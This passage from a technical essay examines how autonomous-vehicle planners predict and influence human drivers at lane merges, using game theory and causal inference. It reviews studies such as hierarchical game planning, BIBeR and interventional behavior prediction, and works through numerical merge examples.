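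A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two pure ones, meaning equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. When A pushes and C yields, A would drop from 4 to 1 by waiting, and C would drop from 2 to −20 by holding. When A waits and C holds, A would drop from 0 to −20 by pushing, and C from 3 to 1 by yielding. Nothing in the definition picks between them. If A has the first equilibrium in mind and C has the second, A pushes, C holds, and they crash while each plays its part in an equilibrium correctly. (There is also an equilibrium with random choices, in which A pushes one time in 12 and C yields 20 times in 23. They would then collide about once in 92 merges, which no manufacturer would accept.)

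Now suppose that C yields to a push only with probability $p$, and holds if A waits. Waiting then gives A 0, and pushing gives

$$4p - 20(1-p) = 24p - 20,$$

which is above zero only when $p > 5/6$, or about 0.83. In the earlier example, C made room with probability 0.8 when A indicated and moved to the edge of its lane. If C responds to a push in the same way, A loses 0.8 on average by pushing, even though four drivers in five give way.

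If A's penalty for a collision is 200, the condition becomes $204p > 200$, so $p$ has to be above about 0.98. The joint forecast from the crowd example gave C a 0.90 probability of easing off, which is high enough to justify pushing when the penalty is 20 but much too low when it is 200.

Showing that $p$ is this high takes a lot of evidence. Even if every driver in a random sample yields, the sample must include at least 17 people to show with 95% confidence that more than five-sixths of drivers would yield, and at least 152 for the threshold of 0.98. Sadigh's study had ten people, and its statistics concern averages.

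### Letting the driver push back

Three of the 2016 planner's four designers also worked on the most direct criticism of it, *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018). Fisac and colleagues object that the planner treats the human as a "pure follower" who takes the AV's trajectory as fixed and adjusts to it. A real driver may try to change what the AV does, for example by closing the gap. The follower would also have to know the AV's trajectory in advance, which is realistic only over very short horizons.

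Their alternative splits planning into two levels. The upper level, which they call strategic, looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps and uses a crude model of how cars move. At each step A acts, C responds to that action, and both choose again from where they end up. C therefore does not need to know what A intends to do four seconds later.

The calculation starts with the last step, finding the best action for A and the likely response from C in every situation on a grid of relative positions, lane positions and relative speeds. It then uses the value of those situations to solve the step before, and so on back to the present. The larger of two versions has 226,800 grid points. Fisac and colleagues computed the values in advance, so the car only has to look them up.

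The lower, tactical level plans the next half-second with a realistic model of the car's motion. It adds the strategic value of the situation where each plan ends to that plan's score. A short plan can therefore score well for putting A in a good position, even if A doesn't benefit from that position until later.

This changes the two-by-two merge considerably, because A no longer has to commit to a single push. In the strategic game, A can edge over for half a second, find that C is holding its speed, and drop back.

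Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane motorway with a simulated human driver. In the harder of two merges, the AV started behind the human's car in the next lane. Both versions with the strategic level completed the merge, while the tactical planner alone overtook but never moved into the human's lane. The benefit did not come only from looking further ahead, because the tactical planner still failed to overtake when its horizon was extended to two seconds. Behind a car travelling at a steady 24 m/s, it braked abruptly and stayed there because it kept predicting that the car would accelerate as hard as possible.

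They had also left out the 2016 method's term for how the driver's response changes with the AV's plan. When they restored it, the AV in the harder merge tried to move across before it had passed the human's car, and hit it. The AV's plan depended on the driver making way in advance, but the driver did not know the AV was going to move across.

The driver in the strategic game is only approximately rational. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to the driver. A higher $\beta$ represents more confidence in the model of the driver, and at zero the driver acts at random. The AV overtook the human's car when $\beta$ was 1 and stayed behind when it was below 0.3.

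Allowing for mistakes in this way is an improvement on perfect rationality, but it covers only some kinds of mistake. In the two-by-two game, the formula makes the probability that C yields to a push

$$\frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta} + e^{-20\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-22\beta}},$$

which is 0.90 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Suppose that the collision would be ten times as bad for C, at −200. The probability that C fails to yield then falls from one in ten to about one in 600 million. That may be reasonable for a driver who has seen A and is weighing the options. A driver who hasn't noticed A, or who assumes like the bus driver in Mountain View that A will stay put, is no less likely to hold because the crash would be severe.

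Within each half-second, the AV is still the leader, because the other vehicle responds to the AV's action and not the other way round. The method also handles only one other vehicle at a time, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

### What two human drivers do at a merge

Experiments at Delft University of Technology used human drivers instead of a simulated one. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), nine pairs of people drove towards a point where two lanes became one. Each person saw both cars from above and controlled only the speed of their own. The two people could not see or hear each other. The researchers asked them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and told them that neither had right of way. All 11 combinations of starting positions and speeds would have led to a crash if nobody reacted.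 Each pair did each combination ten times, and 28 of the 990 merges ended in a collision.

Who went first depended mainly on where the cars started and how fast they were going. Ten combinations of position and speed gave the drivers unequal starts. In five of those, excluding collisions, the same car went first every time, whichever pair was driving. Each extra metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a car's odds of going first. When the start was equal, each car went first about equally often. Those merges also typically took the longest to resolve and produced the most collisions, five in 90.

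These results suggest that people usually choose between the two equilibria by the positions of the cars, which make one equilibrium obvious to both drivers. When the positions favour neither driver, they have to work out who yields as they go, and sometimes they fail. The probability that C yields therefore depends on who is ahead and by how much, so it is not a fixed trait of C's driver. A's position favours it, because it would enter the lane 15 m in front of C, although on a real motorway C would usually have priority.

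The pedal inputs fit less well with the planners described so far. Drivers kept their acceleration constant except at a few key moments, when they changed it. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that people do not continuously optimise. In the 2016 method, every small change in A's plan produces a small change in C's response. If C's driver only reconsiders now and then, A may edge over and get no response at first, then a large one.

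Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, argues that merging needs a joint driver model, which describes what both drivers do and the outcome they produce together. Many existing models have one driver respond to surroundings that do not respond back, but drivers at a merge keep influencing each other. Game theory covers both drivers, but Siebinga objects that it usually assumes rational maximisers who don't communicate, whereas drivers signal their intentions by how they move. Siebinga also tested a driver model based on inverse reinforcement learning against recordings from a German motorway, and it generalised poorly.

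In Siebinga's own model, each driver has a plan and forms a belief about the other's plan from how the other car moves. Together, the plan and the belief imply a level of risk. The driver keeps the plan until that risk passes a personal threshold, then looks for a new plan that is good enough, not necessarily the best. The model reproduced who went first in the experiment, the gaps between the cars, the pattern of pedal inputs, and even the misunderstandings in which both drivers begin by doing the same thing. But it covers only two cars that cannot steer, and extending it to ordinary traffic is still an open problem.

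Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, had people in a driving simulator merge with an AV that used the 2016 planner, and compared this with merges between two people. Besides merging success, they measured how safe people felt, how they rated the other car's driving and how hard they had to work, and found important differences in the drivers' experiences. They also point out that researchers mostly test such planners on simulated drivers, using simple models, including reward maximisers, that misrepresent how people drive.

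### Every vehicle replies in turn

*Driving is a Game*, published in December 2025, drops the assumption of a single leader and follower. In its method, Bayesian iterative best response (BIBeR), the vehicles take turns responding to one another's current choices. If no vehicle can do better by changing only its own choice, they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

BIBeR starts from the parts of an ordinary predict-then-plan system. A rule-based generator proposes 128 trajectories for the AV over the next four seconds. A neural network, trained on recorded driving, predicts five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle separately and assigns each one a probability. BIBeR then keeps all the trajectories fixed and changes only a weight on each one, which multiplies its initial probability.

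In each round, BIBeR takes each vehicle in turn and rescores its trajectories against the current weights of the other vehicles' trajectories. A trajectory loses points if it collides with another vehicle's trajectory or comes too close to it, and it loses more if the other trajectory has a high weight. The AV's trajectories also gain points for progress and comfort. BIBeR then multiplies each trajectory's weight by $e^{cR}$, where $R$ is its score and $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1. After ten rounds, the AV takes its most probable trajectory.

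The confidence depends on how well the game has been predicting each driver. BIBeR compares where a vehicle actually went with the network's original forecast and with the version that the game has reweighted. If the observed position was four times as probable under the original forecast, Bayes' rule lowers a confidence of 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 4} = 0.2.$$

At low confidence the weights barely move, and the planner behaves more like a predict-then-plan system.

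A reduced version of the merge shows what the rounds do. Give A two trajectories, entering and staying, and give C two, slowing and holding. As in *Driving is a Game*, a collision costs 1.5, averaged over the other car's trajectories according to their weights. Let entering earn A 0.3 for progress. All weights start at 1, and those for staying and slowing remain there. With full confidence, the other two develop like this:

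| Round | Weight on A entering | Weight on C holding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 0.0002 |

At first, A does better by staying in its lane. But BIBeR rewards only the AV for progress, so C gains nothing by holding its speed, and the weight on holding falls every round. By round seven, A prefers to enter. If the network had originally given C a 70% probability of holding, that probability would be below 0.1% after ten rounds, without any new observation of C. With a confidence of 0.2 in the predictions about C, A's weight on entering instead falls to 0.05, and A stays in its lane.

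In BIBeR, the surrounding drivers are rational only in the sense that they try to avoid collisions and close passes. Their wish to get somewhere is reflected only in the network's initial probabilities. The confidence estimate corrects for drivers who don't fit this description, but only after their behavior shows that they don't.

The main test used 30 simulated lane changes in light to heavy traffic, where a neural network trained to behave like human drivers controlled the other cars. BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100. The planner that supplies its proposals, which assumes that other cars continue at constant velocity, scored 63.4. Most of the improvement was in safety margins. BIBeR kept an acceptable time to collision in 26 of the 30 scenarios, compared with 20 for the other planner. But BIBeR made slightly less progress, and its ride was comfortable in 22 scenarios, compared with 28 for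 the other planner.

On a larger set of mostly routine scenarios, BIBeR scored slightly lower than the simpler planner, 87.4 to 88.5. It also scored lower on the 30 lane changes when the other cars followed a standard car-following formula, 81.2 to 84.1, though a version that first filtered the proposals with constant-velocity forecasts scored slightly higher than the simpler planner. How much a planner gains from reasoning about other drivers' responses evidently depends on how those drivers behave, and all the drivers in these tests were simulated.

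Two further results show how the method chooses between equilibria. BIBeR always updates the AV first, and the other vehicles then tend to adapt to it. When the researchers updated the AV last, it behaved more like a predict-then-plan system and its performance dropped significantly. The AV therefore keeps some of a leader's advantage, even though the method doesn't designate a leader. BIBeR also did worse with joint forecasts than with separate ones, scoring 49.4 instead of 55.6 on a wider set of 80 difficult scenarios. According to *Driving is a Game*, a joint forecast already fixes how the interaction will be resolved, so the planner has to follow that outcome even if another would suit the AV better.

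### Searching for a pair of plans that neither driver would change

*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Rahal and colleagues, 2026) searches for an equilibrium directly and tests the method on a real car sharing a junction with a human driver. In a generalised Nash equilibrium problem, each party's choice limits the other's options, whereas in an ordinary game those options are fixed. If C holds its speed, for example, A can no longer choose a trajectory that passes through C.

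The method scores each car's trajectory by its safety, comfort and the time it takes. For any pair of trajectories, one for each car, it calculates how much each driver could gain by switching to another permitted trajectory while the other driver keeps the same one, and adds the two gains. If the total is zero, neither driver has a reason to switch, and the pair is an equilibrium.

In the two-by-two merge, the total is 5 if A waits and C yields, because A could gain 3 by pushing instead and C could gain 2 by holding. If A pushes and C holds, they break the shared rule against collisions, so the total counts as infinite. The total is zero if A pushes and C yields, and also if A waits and C holds. A search for the lowest total could therefore return either of these outcomes, while C's driver may expect the other.

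Real cars can choose from far more than two trajectories. Naidja and colleagues search for a solution with particle swarm optimisation, which starts with many candidate pairs of trajectories and adjusts them repeatedly. Each candidate moves towards the best pair it has reached so far and the best pair that any candidate has reached. To save time, the solver compares each candidate with only a random sample of alternatives. A total of zero therefore means that no alternative in the sample was better, but there may be a better one outside it. With 160 options for each car, the solver took 48.5 milliseconds on average over 100 runs. BIBeR took about 257 milliseconds with ten rounds, although it also had to forecast and handle all the surrounding traffic.

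The trials took place on a test track in Versailles, at a junction without signals. An automated Renault Zoé and a human-driven car approached from opposite directions, and both turned left across the same area. In one trial, the Zoé predicted after about two seconds that the human-driven car would clear the area first. It slowed to around 2 m/s and crossed without stopping once that car had gone. In the other trial, the human-driven car was still far away, so the Zoé slowed to 3.5 m/s for the turn and went first.

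These trials show that the method can run on a real car and produce sensible driving. They are weaker evidence that it can negotiate who goes first, because in both cases the cars' positions made the order fairly clear, as in most of the Delft merges. A harder test would start the two cars level, or have the human driver try to go first after the Zoé had planned to.

The method also makes strong assumptions about that driver. The AV solves the driver's problem along with its own, using the same kind of cost function for both. It assumes that the driver minimises this cost without error and respects the shared limits, including the one against collisions. The method has no equivalent of BIBeR's confidence estimate, which would weaken those assumptions for a driver who keeps departing from them. It also handles only two vehicles. Each additional vehicle would add another path and speed profile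 to the search, plus a separate rule against colliding with each vehicle already included. The five-vehicle merge would need ten such rules instead of one.

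## Does data on how drivers responded show how they would respond to the vehicle?

A planner based on game theory predicts C's response from assumptions about what C's driver wants. Engineers can instead train a model on recorded traffic, which shows what drivers did when somebody merged in front of them. They can use these recordings to predict what C will do if A merges now, but only under certain conditions.

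*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, illustrates this limit of data with an example about young drivers. Accident records can show whether 16-year-old drivers crash more often than 18-year-olds, but not whether raising the driving age to 18 would prevent crashes. The 18-year-olds in the records may crash less only because they have had two more years of practice, and under the new law 18-year-olds would be beginners.

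A conditional forecast has the same limitation, since it covers only drivers whom somebody chose to merge in front of. An interventional forecast describes what drivers in C's position would do if A were made to merge, whatever the circumstances. The planner needs an interventional forecast because it tests trajectories that the circumstances may not have favoured. The two forecasts agree if the people who merged in the recordings relied only on information the model also has.

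### How a conditional model learns from recordings

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained such a model on 19 million scenes of city and suburban traffic recorded by Waymo, equal to 18 years of continuous driving. In each scene they picked one vehicle at random to stand in for the AV. In 95% of the training examples, they gave the neural network that vehicle's actual motion over the next 15 seconds, along with the map, the traffic lights and two seconds of everyone's past motion. They withheld the vehicle's future motion in the other 5% so that the network could also learn to make ordinary forecasts.

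For each of the other vehicles, the network produces a set of possible trajectories, with a probability for each and a margin of error around each point. The training procedure finds the trajectory that ends closest to where the vehicle really went, then adjusts the network to make that trajectory more probable and bring it closer to the recorded one.

To use the trained network for planning, an engineer replaces the recorded future with a candidate plan. The network then predicts what another agent will do if the vehicle follows that plan. At the merge, the planner might query the network once with A entering ahead of C and once with A staying in its lane, then compare the two forecasts of C.

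Across more than eight million pairs of vehicles, giving the network one vehicle's future trajectory reduced its average error in forecasting the other's from 3.49 m to 3.14 m, or about 10%. This average weights the errors of the six most likely trajectories by their probability. The error of the best of the six fell by only 3%, so the extra information mostly improved predictions of which manoeuvre the other driver would choose.

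Tolstaya and colleagues had to measure this accuracy on recorded trajectories, since no recording contains the response to a plan that nobody carried out. They also report a case in which the model could mislead a planner. Two cars in parallel lanes slowed together at a junction because the lights had changed, and the model cannot distinguish this from one car slowing because of the other. If an AV used the model to predict the effect of braking there, the forecast could show the neighbouring car braking too, even if the lights were going to stay green.

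They suggest first checking how probable the candidate plan is in ordinary traffic. That check would catch bizarre plans, but it would not catch a plan to brake at a junction, because such braking is ordinary.

### Courteous and hurried drivers

The same problem can arise at the merge. Suppose that half of all drivers in C's position are courteous and yield 95% of the time when someone merges in front of them. The other half are hurried and yield 20% of the time. People waiting to merge can often tell which kind they are dealing with, perhaps from a nod or from how the driver treated the previous car, and the model doesn't have these cues. They start to merge in 90% of the courteous cases and 10% of the hurried ones. In 2,000 recorded encounters, that gives:

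| Driver behind | Encounters | Merges | Yields after a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 1,000 | 900 | 855 |
| Hurried | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,000 | 875 |

The recorded yield rate after a merge is 875 out of 1,000, or 87.5%. Courteous drivers make up half of the encounters but nine-tenths of the merges, so

$$p(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}) = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.875.$$

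Now let A merge in all 2,000 encounters. Of the courteous drivers, 950 yield, and of the hurried ones 200, which makes 1,150 out of 2,000. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this situation, in which $do(\text{merge})$ means that something sets the action from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes:

$$p(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{merge})) = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.575.$$

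The yield rates of the two kinds of driver are the same in both formulas. Only their shares differ. If $\theta$ stands for the kind of driver, the general forms are

$$p(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{merge}),$$

$$p(\text{yield} \mid do(\text{merge})) = \sum_\theta p(\text{yield} \mid \text{merge}, \theta)\; p(\theta).$$

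In the two-by-two game, pushing was worthwhile only if C yielded with a probability above 5/6, or about 83%. The conditional probability of 87.5% is above that threshold, but the interventional probability of 57.5% is far below it. A planner that relied on the recordings would predict a gain of 1 point per merge but would actually lose 6.2 points on average.

More recordings would not help, because they would only make the 87.5% estimate more precise. The gap would widen if the recorded drivers were better at judging whom to merge in front of. If they always recognised courteous drivers and merged only in front of them, the recorded yield rate would rise to 95%, while the rate for an AV that merged regardless would still be 57.5%. Checking whether the plan is common in the recordings would not reveal the problem either, since people merged in half of all the encounters.

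The problem would disappear if the model's inputs showed what kind of driver C has. The model would then forecast a yield rate of 95% or 20%, depending on the driver, and either forecast would be correct for A. The inputs that Tolstaya and colleagues list include speed, acceleration and indicators over the past two seconds. These can show that a driver has just begun to drop back, but not that the driver nodded or what happened ten seconds ago.

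### When the AV treats its own move as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mistake for any model that learns from an expert's actions and then chooses actions itself. In its simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so every box opened in the records contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will predict a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

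Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the contents because the contents had caused it. They did not cause the model's choice, so that choice is not evidence about them. A merging person corresponds to the expert, and C's courtesy corresponds to the prize.

In another example, a model made a series of choices among five options. One option gave a reward 75% of the time, and the others did so 25% of the time. The model had learned from an expert who picked the best option 60% of the time. When it counted its own past choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them. In one run, it chose the same poor option in 19 of 20 rounds and received five rewards. When it counted only the rewards as evidence, it tried more options and settled mostly on the best one.

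An AV updates its forecast several times a second, and the input each time includes its own recent movements. Suppose A edges over and C holds its speed. Before the move, there was a 50% chance that C's driver was courteous. Courteous drivers hold their speed in 5% of cases and hurried ones in 80%, so the chance should now be about 6%. But if the model treats A's move as though a perceptive human had made it, its estimate is 90% before it accounts for C's response, and falls only to 36% afterward.

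Ortega and colleagues can remove this fault through training if an expert is available to say what they would have done in each situation the model's actions lead to. They considered it an open problem to do this with recordings alone, and they stress that even a dataset with every possible sequence of events would not solve it. The engineer has to add assumptions about the hidden cause. An ordinary conditional model is good enough if there is no hidden cause or if the observations reveal it.

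### Reactions to moves that A has not made yet

A conditional forecast can be overconfident even if every driver is alike. Suppose someone edges over, and C eases off during the next second with probability 0.6. The person then completes the merge in 95% of the cases where C eased off, and in 10% of those where C held. Among all recordings of the complete manoeuvre, edging over and then entering, the share in which C eased off is

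$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93.$$

If A commits to the whole manoeuvre from the start, C will ease off in only 60% of cases. In the recordings, A's actions in the second half of the manoeuvre are excellent evidence of what C did in the first half, but they cannot change what C did.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, identified this fault in conditional models, arguing that such a model in effect forecasts drivers who know the AV's plan in advance. They demonstrated this by simulating two cars approaching a point where their paths cross, both 15 m away. The human's car was doing 8 m/s and the AV 5 m/s, so the AV would normally have given way. Its plan was instead to accelerate at 5 m/s² to 10 m/s. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the simulated AV carried out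 the plan, some of the human drivers did not yield, those who did began to slow much later than forecast, and there were collisions.

They propose two remedies. An engineer can design the network so that later steps of the AV's plan cannot affect the forecast of earlier reactions, or train a joint model of all the vehicles and then make the modeled AV follow the plan when forecasting.

Accuracy on recordings cannot show whether a remedy has worked. The people in the recordings reacted to each other, so a model that uses the clue will always score better than one that doesn't. Tang and colleagues therefore designed a separate test and tried it on Trajectron++, a published forecasting network, with nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. They split the six-second future of the vehicle that stood in for the AV into three two-second parts. They calculated how much each part improved the forecast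 of other vehicles' motion over the first two seconds, using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all combinations of the other inputs. If the forecast is interventional, the second and third parts should contribute nothing.

In Trajectron++, the later parts of the vehicle's plan contributed to the forecasts. The first part reduced the error in another vehicle's predicted position after two seconds by 3.3 cm on average, the second by 1.2 cm and the third by 1.1 cm. The network condensed the whole plan into one summary and used it to infer the other drivers' intentions before forecasting any movement. After Tang and colleagues prevented this, the contributions of the later parts fell to zero, apart from random variation.

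These differences of a few centimetres, which would not matter to a planner in themselves, are averages over traffic in which most vehicles hardly interact. Giving the original network the AV's future improved its result from 1.86 to 1.61 on a standard score for how well the predicted probabilities fit the recordings (lower is better). With the route blocked, the score was 1.77, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent benefit had come from information that no real driver would have.

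Some of the 10% improvement that Tolstaya and colleagues found may have the same cause, because their network receives the whole 15-second plan at once. Current benchmarks would not reveal this, since they typically test forecasts that ignore the AV's plan, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). Researchers continue to publish models that take the AV's future trajectory as an input, such as the one in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026).

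### Forecasts in which nobody reacts

Conditional models can also make the opposite error. For *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), Huang, Liu and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 scenes from Waymo's public dataset and queried it with 10 to 30 candidate plans for each situation. In most of their examples, the forecasts changed sensibly with the plan. For instance, a car at a junction without signals was forecast to go first if the AV planned to stop, and to give way if the AV planned to go. But for some plans, the model forecast that other vehicles would keep going and hit the AV.

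Huang and colleagues attribute this to plans that differ too much from the training data. They admit that no recording shows how the same driver would react to several different plans, but argue that the model can generalise across many scenes in which people did different things. This works for common plans if the scenes are comparable. They are not comparable if people merged mostly in front of courteous drivers. For rare plans, the model has little data to generalise from.

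They see little danger in the missing reactions because a planner will discard any plan that leads to a predicted collision. But at the merge, discarding such plans makes the AV freeze. If people seldom enter a gap as tight as the one in front of A, the forecast may show C driving straight into A, and A will stay in its lane, just as it would with a predict-then-plan system.

Whether the forecast reacts at all also depends on where the plan enters the network. When Huang and colleagues added it only at the last stage, the forecasts were worse than with no plan. Tolstaya and colleagues ran the same test and found almost no benefit. Both groups got their 10% improvement by feeding the plan in early, but an early summary of the whole plan also gave Trajectron++ information it should not have had. A good design has to feed the plan in early but keep each step from affecting the forecast until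 the AV would have taken that step.

### Two planners that use a step-by-step traffic model

A traffic model that works in short time steps has this property automatically. One example is SMART, a neural network that generates traffic roughly as a language model generates text. INTERACT and another planner from 2026 both make A follow a given plan and use SMART to simulate everyone else.

Distelzweig and colleagues call this overwriting of A's movements "exact conditioning", but in Tang and colleagues' terms it is an intervention. Suppose SMART simulates 100 merges with the drivers who ease off with probability 0.6, and C eases off in 60 and holds in 40. Overwriting A's later movements doesn't change those counts, so the forecast is 60%. Actual conditioning would also weight each simulation by how likely a person would have been to complete the merge in it, which is 0.95 if C eases off and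 0.1 if C holds, and the forecast would be 93%. Overwriting is simpler and gives a planner the better forecast.

The planner still can't forecast C without a plan for A, or choose a good plan without a forecast of C. Both planners avoid this circularity by starting from specific candidate plans.

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, generate the candidates at random. Their planner takes the current sequence of steering and acceleration commands and makes many slightly different copies. It sorts these into groups of similar plans and has SMART simulate several possible responses to one plan from each group. Each copy then gets a cost, which covers progress and the risk of collision, with the more probable responses counting for more. The new plan is an average of all the copies in which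 those with a low cost have far more weight. A carries out the first command and the process starts again. (SMART has never simulated the average itself, so the planner relies on the best copies being similar to one another.)

INTERACT starts with five quite different four-second plans and one forecast for each. The planner then improves each plan against its own forecast by trying 24 variations, keeping the best six, generating new variations around those, and repeating this ten times. The forecast stays fixed during the search, so a penalty keeps each plan close to the original version, which SMART used to make the forecast. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the AV made more progress but more often came too close to a collision, and its score for time to collision fell by more than six points out of 100. The search had found plans that scored well only because their forecasts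 no longer applied to them.

A's plan could also change during the simulated seconds in response to what the other vehicles do, a possibility Konstantinidis and colleagues mention. This is closer to how a real AV drives, since it can abandon a merge halfway.

### What the planners gained

Mustafa and colleagues ran their planner 20 times in each of three simulated situations, with drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. They compared it with four alternatives that also used SMART:

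| | Collisions, joining from a slip road | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Predict-then-plan | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Forecast based on the previous plan only | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Only the likeliest response to each plan | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Response probabilities fixed over time | 15% | 10% | 30% |

On the slip road, all three alternatives whose forecasts depended on A's plan had more collisions than predict-then-plan. One of them kept only the most likely response, which can lead to more collisions because the planner treats C as certain to yield even if the probability is only 0.575.

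A planner with no collisions in 20 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 14%. In the remaining situation, a merge into an adjacent lane, the full planner succeeded in 75% of runs and the alternatives in 37.5% to 62.5%. Success rates of 37.5% and 62.5% are impossible with 20 runs, though they would fit 16, and Mustafa and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

Distelzweig and colleagues isolated the value of predicting reactions more directly, by running INTERACT with SMART's ordinary forecasts instead of forecasts that depended on A's plan. On 30 simulated lane changes in traffic, the score dropped from 89.1 to 84.7. The AV was just as safe but made less progress, as one would expect if ignoring reactions makes a planner too cautious. Assuming that every other car would hold its velocity gave 85.3, slightly better than the ordinary learned forecasts. On a broader set of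 difficult scenarios, leaving out the reactions raised the score by only 0.14.

### Which causal assumptions remain untested

Forcing A to follow its plan inside SMART does not correct for the difference between courteous and hurried drivers. SMART has learned from recordings how often drivers ease off when somebody edges over. If people edged over mainly in front of courteous drivers, the learned frequency is too high for drivers in general, and it stays too high when the planner sets A's movements. Mustafa and colleagues show an example in which an assertive plan raises the predicted probability that the other driver will cooperate. Assertive driving may well persuade people to yield, but the same rise would appear if the assertive drivers in the recordings had edged over only when the other driver was already likely to yield.

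Simulated tests can expose this fault only if the simulated drivers are sometimes unwilling to yield. If they always brake for whatever enters their lane, the test will never penalise a planner for expecting too much courtesy. Mustafa and colleagues included drivers who were sometimes unwilling to yield, and set their willingness independently of what the AV did, so their test is fairer than most. Neither kind of test shows how often real drivers yield.

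*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that adding an action to a model's inputs does not reveal how the world would respond to an action nobody took. Predicting that response requires explicit assumptions about causes, supported where possible by experiments. For the merge, the main assumption is that the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the human driver's decision to merge and the other driver's response. Another is that people respond to an AV as they would to a human driver who moved in the same way. They may respond differently if they recognise the AV and expect it to give way.

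In a simulator, it is easy to collect data that don't depend on the first assumption. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) took 606 situations from the driving simulator CARLA and continued each in 13 ways. In one, the expert driving program carried on as normal. In the others, the researchers made the vehicle accelerate, brake or steer to either side for 2.5 seconds, at three strengths, whether or not the moment was suitable. A model trained on these data and told the action predicted the vehicle's own path with an average error of 2.2 m, compared with 4.2 m for one that wasn't told the action. The researchers do not claim to have measured exact causal effects, partly because they had to replay each route from the beginning and the traffic did not always match perfectly. Another limitation is that software, not people, controlled the other vehicles.

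An AV's own logs could provide similar data about real people. The software's decision to merge depends only on its inputs, so a driver's unrecorded nod can't have influenced it. An analyst could then compare how drivers responded when the AV merged and when it didn't, in situations that looked the same to the software. But this comparison is impossible if the software always makes the same choice in the same situation.

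An operator could avoid that problem by randomising a harmless choice. When it is equally safe for the AV to stay in the centre of its lane or to indicate and move to the edge, the software could pick one at random and record what the driver behind does. If the true yield rate were 57.5%, 40 moves to the edge would measure it to within about 15 percentage points, enough to rule out 87.5%. The result would apply to real drivers responding to a real AV, but only for this gentle move and the safe situations in which the operator was willing to randomise.

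## How should the vehicle act when it does not know what a driver intends?

A could know exactly how often drivers yield and still not know what kind of person is driving C. In the earlier example, 57.5% of drivers would yield if A merged regardless, but that figure averages courteous drivers, who yield 95% of the time, and hurried ones, who yield 20% of the time. A gains by pushing in front of a courteous driver but loses heavily if the driver is hurried, so it benefits from learning something about this driver before committing to the merge.

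### Updating a belief about one driver

A belief state is a probability distribution over the things an AV cannot observe directly. Here it can be a single number, $b$, the probability that C's driver is courteous. When the driver responds in some way $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b' = \frac{b\; p(o \mid \text{courteous})}{b\; p(o \mid \text{courteous}) + (1-b)\; p(o \mid \text{hurried})}$$

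Suppose A gives C a small nudge, which means that it indicates and moves slightly towards the middle lane without entering it. A courteous driver eases off with probability 0.8 and a hurried one with probability 0.2. Half of all drivers are courteous, so $b$ starts at 0.5. If C eases off, $b$ rises to 0.8, and the forecast yield rate becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.80.$$

In the two-by-two game, pushing paid only above 5/6, or about 83%, so A should not enter yet. The last column of this table uses the payoffs from that game:

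| What C has done after A's nudges | Belief that the driver is courteous | Forecast yield rate | A's average gain from pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 57.5% | −6.2 |
| Eased off once | 0.80 | 80% | −0.8 |
| Eased off twice | 0.94 | 91% | +1.7 |
| Held its speed once | 0.20 | 35% | −11.6 |
| Eased off once and held once | 0.50 | 57.5% | −6.2 |

The merge is worthwhile only if C eases off twice in a row, which happens in about 34% of encounters. The rule treats only C's responses as evidence, not A's own decision to nudge, so A avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

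The increase from 80% to 91% is justified only if the two responses are independent given the driver's type. If C eased off both times because B was slowing down ahead, the second response adds no evidence. A planner that updates its estimate five times a second might make the same mistake by counting one second of easing off as five separate responses, which would raise the probability that the driver is courteous to 99.9%.

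There is also a limit to what A can learn by nudging. Even if A were certain that the driver was courteous, its forecast would be only 95%. With a collision penalty of 200 instead of 20, pushing requires about 98%, which A cannot reach however many times it nudges. A therefore also needs a way to back out.

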